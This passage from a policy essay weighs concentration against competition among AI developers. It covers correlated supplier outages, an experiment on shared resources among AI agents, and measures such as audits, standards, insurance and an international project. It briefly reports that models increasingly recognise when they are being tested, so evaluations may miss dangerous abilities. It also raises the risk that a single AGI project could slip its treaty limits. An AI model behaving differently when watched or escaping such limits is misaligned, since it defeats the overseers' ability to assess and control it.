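Adding suppliers shrinks only the second part. If a cloud that all ten suppliers use is down 0.5% of the time, the ministry loses every supplier at least 0.5% of the time, so having ten suppliers instead of one only halves the risk.

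AI companies share much of their infrastructure, including rented data centres and the factories that make their chips. A ministry that used Anthropic's Claude and kept Google's Gemini as a backup might find both running in Google's data centres. A chip shortage would take effect more slowly than a cloud outage, since existing chips would keep running, but it could stop every supplier from expanding in an emergency.

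Suppliers can also fail one after another. If three of ten equal suppliers fail and their customers all switch, each of the other seven has to handle 43% more work. Microsoft's email servers overloaded one another in this way in November 2026, and the same could happen between companies.

Training methods are harder to check than data centres. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, note that many AI systems are built on a few underlying models and may inherit the same faults. Ten models trained on similar data could all misjudge the same unusual symptom, and comparing their answers wouldn't reveal the mistake.

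Choi and colleagues also show that similarity can make a race worse. In their model, two firms decide whether to release a product now or test it further. Releasing first is most profitable if the rival's product also turns out to be safe, because the first firm has then taken customers from a serious competitor. If one product is safe, a similar one is more likely to be safe too, so similarity increases the temptation to go first. Under other conditions, each firm waits for the other to take the risk. The result is theoretical and doesn't measure how often AI services fail together, which would require outage records from several suppliers over the same period.

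In the first illustration, however, similarity lowers the risk. If the whole 2% risk came from one flaw in a method that all ten developers used, they would all be safe or all be dangerous, and the chance of a catastrophe would be 2% instead of 18%. Diversity therefore protects against loss of service, but it adds ways for a catastrophe to happen when any one developer can cause it.

### When separate AI agents share a resource

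Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested how well AI agents manage something shared that can't satisfy every user. Either one agent served all the users, or each user had a separate agent and the agents could message one another. The users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. In each of these four settings, separate agents did worse than a single agent on average across scenarios.

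With the computing budget, a single agent running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for separate agents. Many agents in large teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

In the clinic, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar and find new appointments for the people they displaced. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, the single Opus 5 agent succeeded 85% of the time, while separate agents succeeded 70% of the time. For 80% of the urgent patients whom the separate agents failed, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end, so missing information was often not the problem.

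Better rules helped. When the researchers told the clinic's agents to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers, the separate Opus 5 agents' success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 71% to 95%. The single agent had scored 84% without those instructions. In the computing budget task, teams of four and eight beat the single agent when they were given a leader that told the others to put the most valuable work first.

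The experiment is weak evidence about competition between companies. The agents weren't trying to win a market, had no shareholders and couldn't cause a catastrophe by working too fast. The single agent also had no interests of its own, whereas a monopoly could favour its best customers or raise its prices. Each team's agents all ran on the same model, so the experiment can't show what diversity between developers would add.

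It is more relevant to an emergency in which hospitals' AI agents compete for the same beds or servers. Even in that case, the results support having clear priorities and someone to set them more than they support having a single company.

### Measures that combine the advantages

**Outside audits** suit people who accept that there will be few developers, since auditors can do some of the checking that rivals would otherwise do. In Gan's model, if audits led each of three companies to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. The risk would fall further if the companies didn't use some of the added safety to go faster. Auditors also need to see a developer's secrets, and could leak them. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when someone is testing them, so a test may miss a dangerous ability.

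**Wider access for trusted parties** suits people who want few developers but fear concentrated power. A company can let hospitals, governments and security researchers use its best model without giving them a copy. Forethought suggests that even a single project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. But whoever chooses the trusted parties can later change the list, and each new user might misuse the model.

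Developers could go further and publish all their research immediately. Nobody could then get ahead by racing, and in Gan's model companies slow to the pace that a common rule would set. In practice, publishing everything would also give the findings to attackers and foreign rivals.

**Competition policy** suits people who want many developers. Carvalho considers it a critical tool because firms in a concentrated AI industry could punish a country or company by cutting off its access. But breaking up a leading developer could add another competitor to the AI race. A regulator could avoid much of that risk by focusing on cloud computing and everyday AI services, where a second supplier makes customers safer without building a more dangerous model.

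Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American antitrust law might prevent companies from coordinating a pause. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wants a waiver from that law, and adds that companies have nobody to ask for one in Europe. Rivals could also use a waiver as cover for fixing prices or keeping out newcomers. Gan would treat agreements on safety and the pace of research separately from agreements on prices or output. This seems the right distinction, though a slower pace could itself protect the leaders' profits.

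**Shared safety standards** suit people who want several developers but fear a race between them. They work best when they bind everyone. In Gan's model, if only one of three companies slows to the pace a common rule would set, the risk falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would bring. Fudenberg and Koh's result suggests that companies should also have to disclose the abilities of unreleased models, so that rivals can see whether everyone follows the standard.

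Insurers could help enforce standards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a money-losing start-up probably worries more about falling behind than about paying for a rare disaster. If the law made it buy catastrophe insurance, the insurer would have a reason to demand precautions. An expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues proposed that developers set up a jointly owned insurer and police one another through it. But insurers have few past AI disasters on which to base prices, and an insurer owned by the developers might be lenient with them.

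Standards also take a larger share of small companies' revenue. A $20 million safety programme is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales and 40% for one with $50 million. Anthropic's Dario Amodei responded in August 2026 to the dispute over whether such rules protect large companies. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he said that it depends on what the regulation contains and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading developers. Exempting small companies would help, as long as their models are not as dangerous as the leaders'. A mistaken standard would be a more serious problem than cost, because every developer would make the same mistake.

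**An international project** suits people who think the race between countries is the greatest danger. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for one. If the main powers joined, none would need to hurry to beat the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest the smaller step of adding a cautious public developer to the market alongside private ones, which they find can help in some conditions.

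Limiting development to a single international project has the most serious drawbacks. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to succeed could turn into a world government without anyone having chosen it. A treaty could limit the project's powers, but a project that strong might ignore it. The project would also be a single supplier, so one fault could stop emergency services in every member country that relied on it. Each member could run a copy of the model on its own computers, which would protect against an outage but give thieves more copies to steal.
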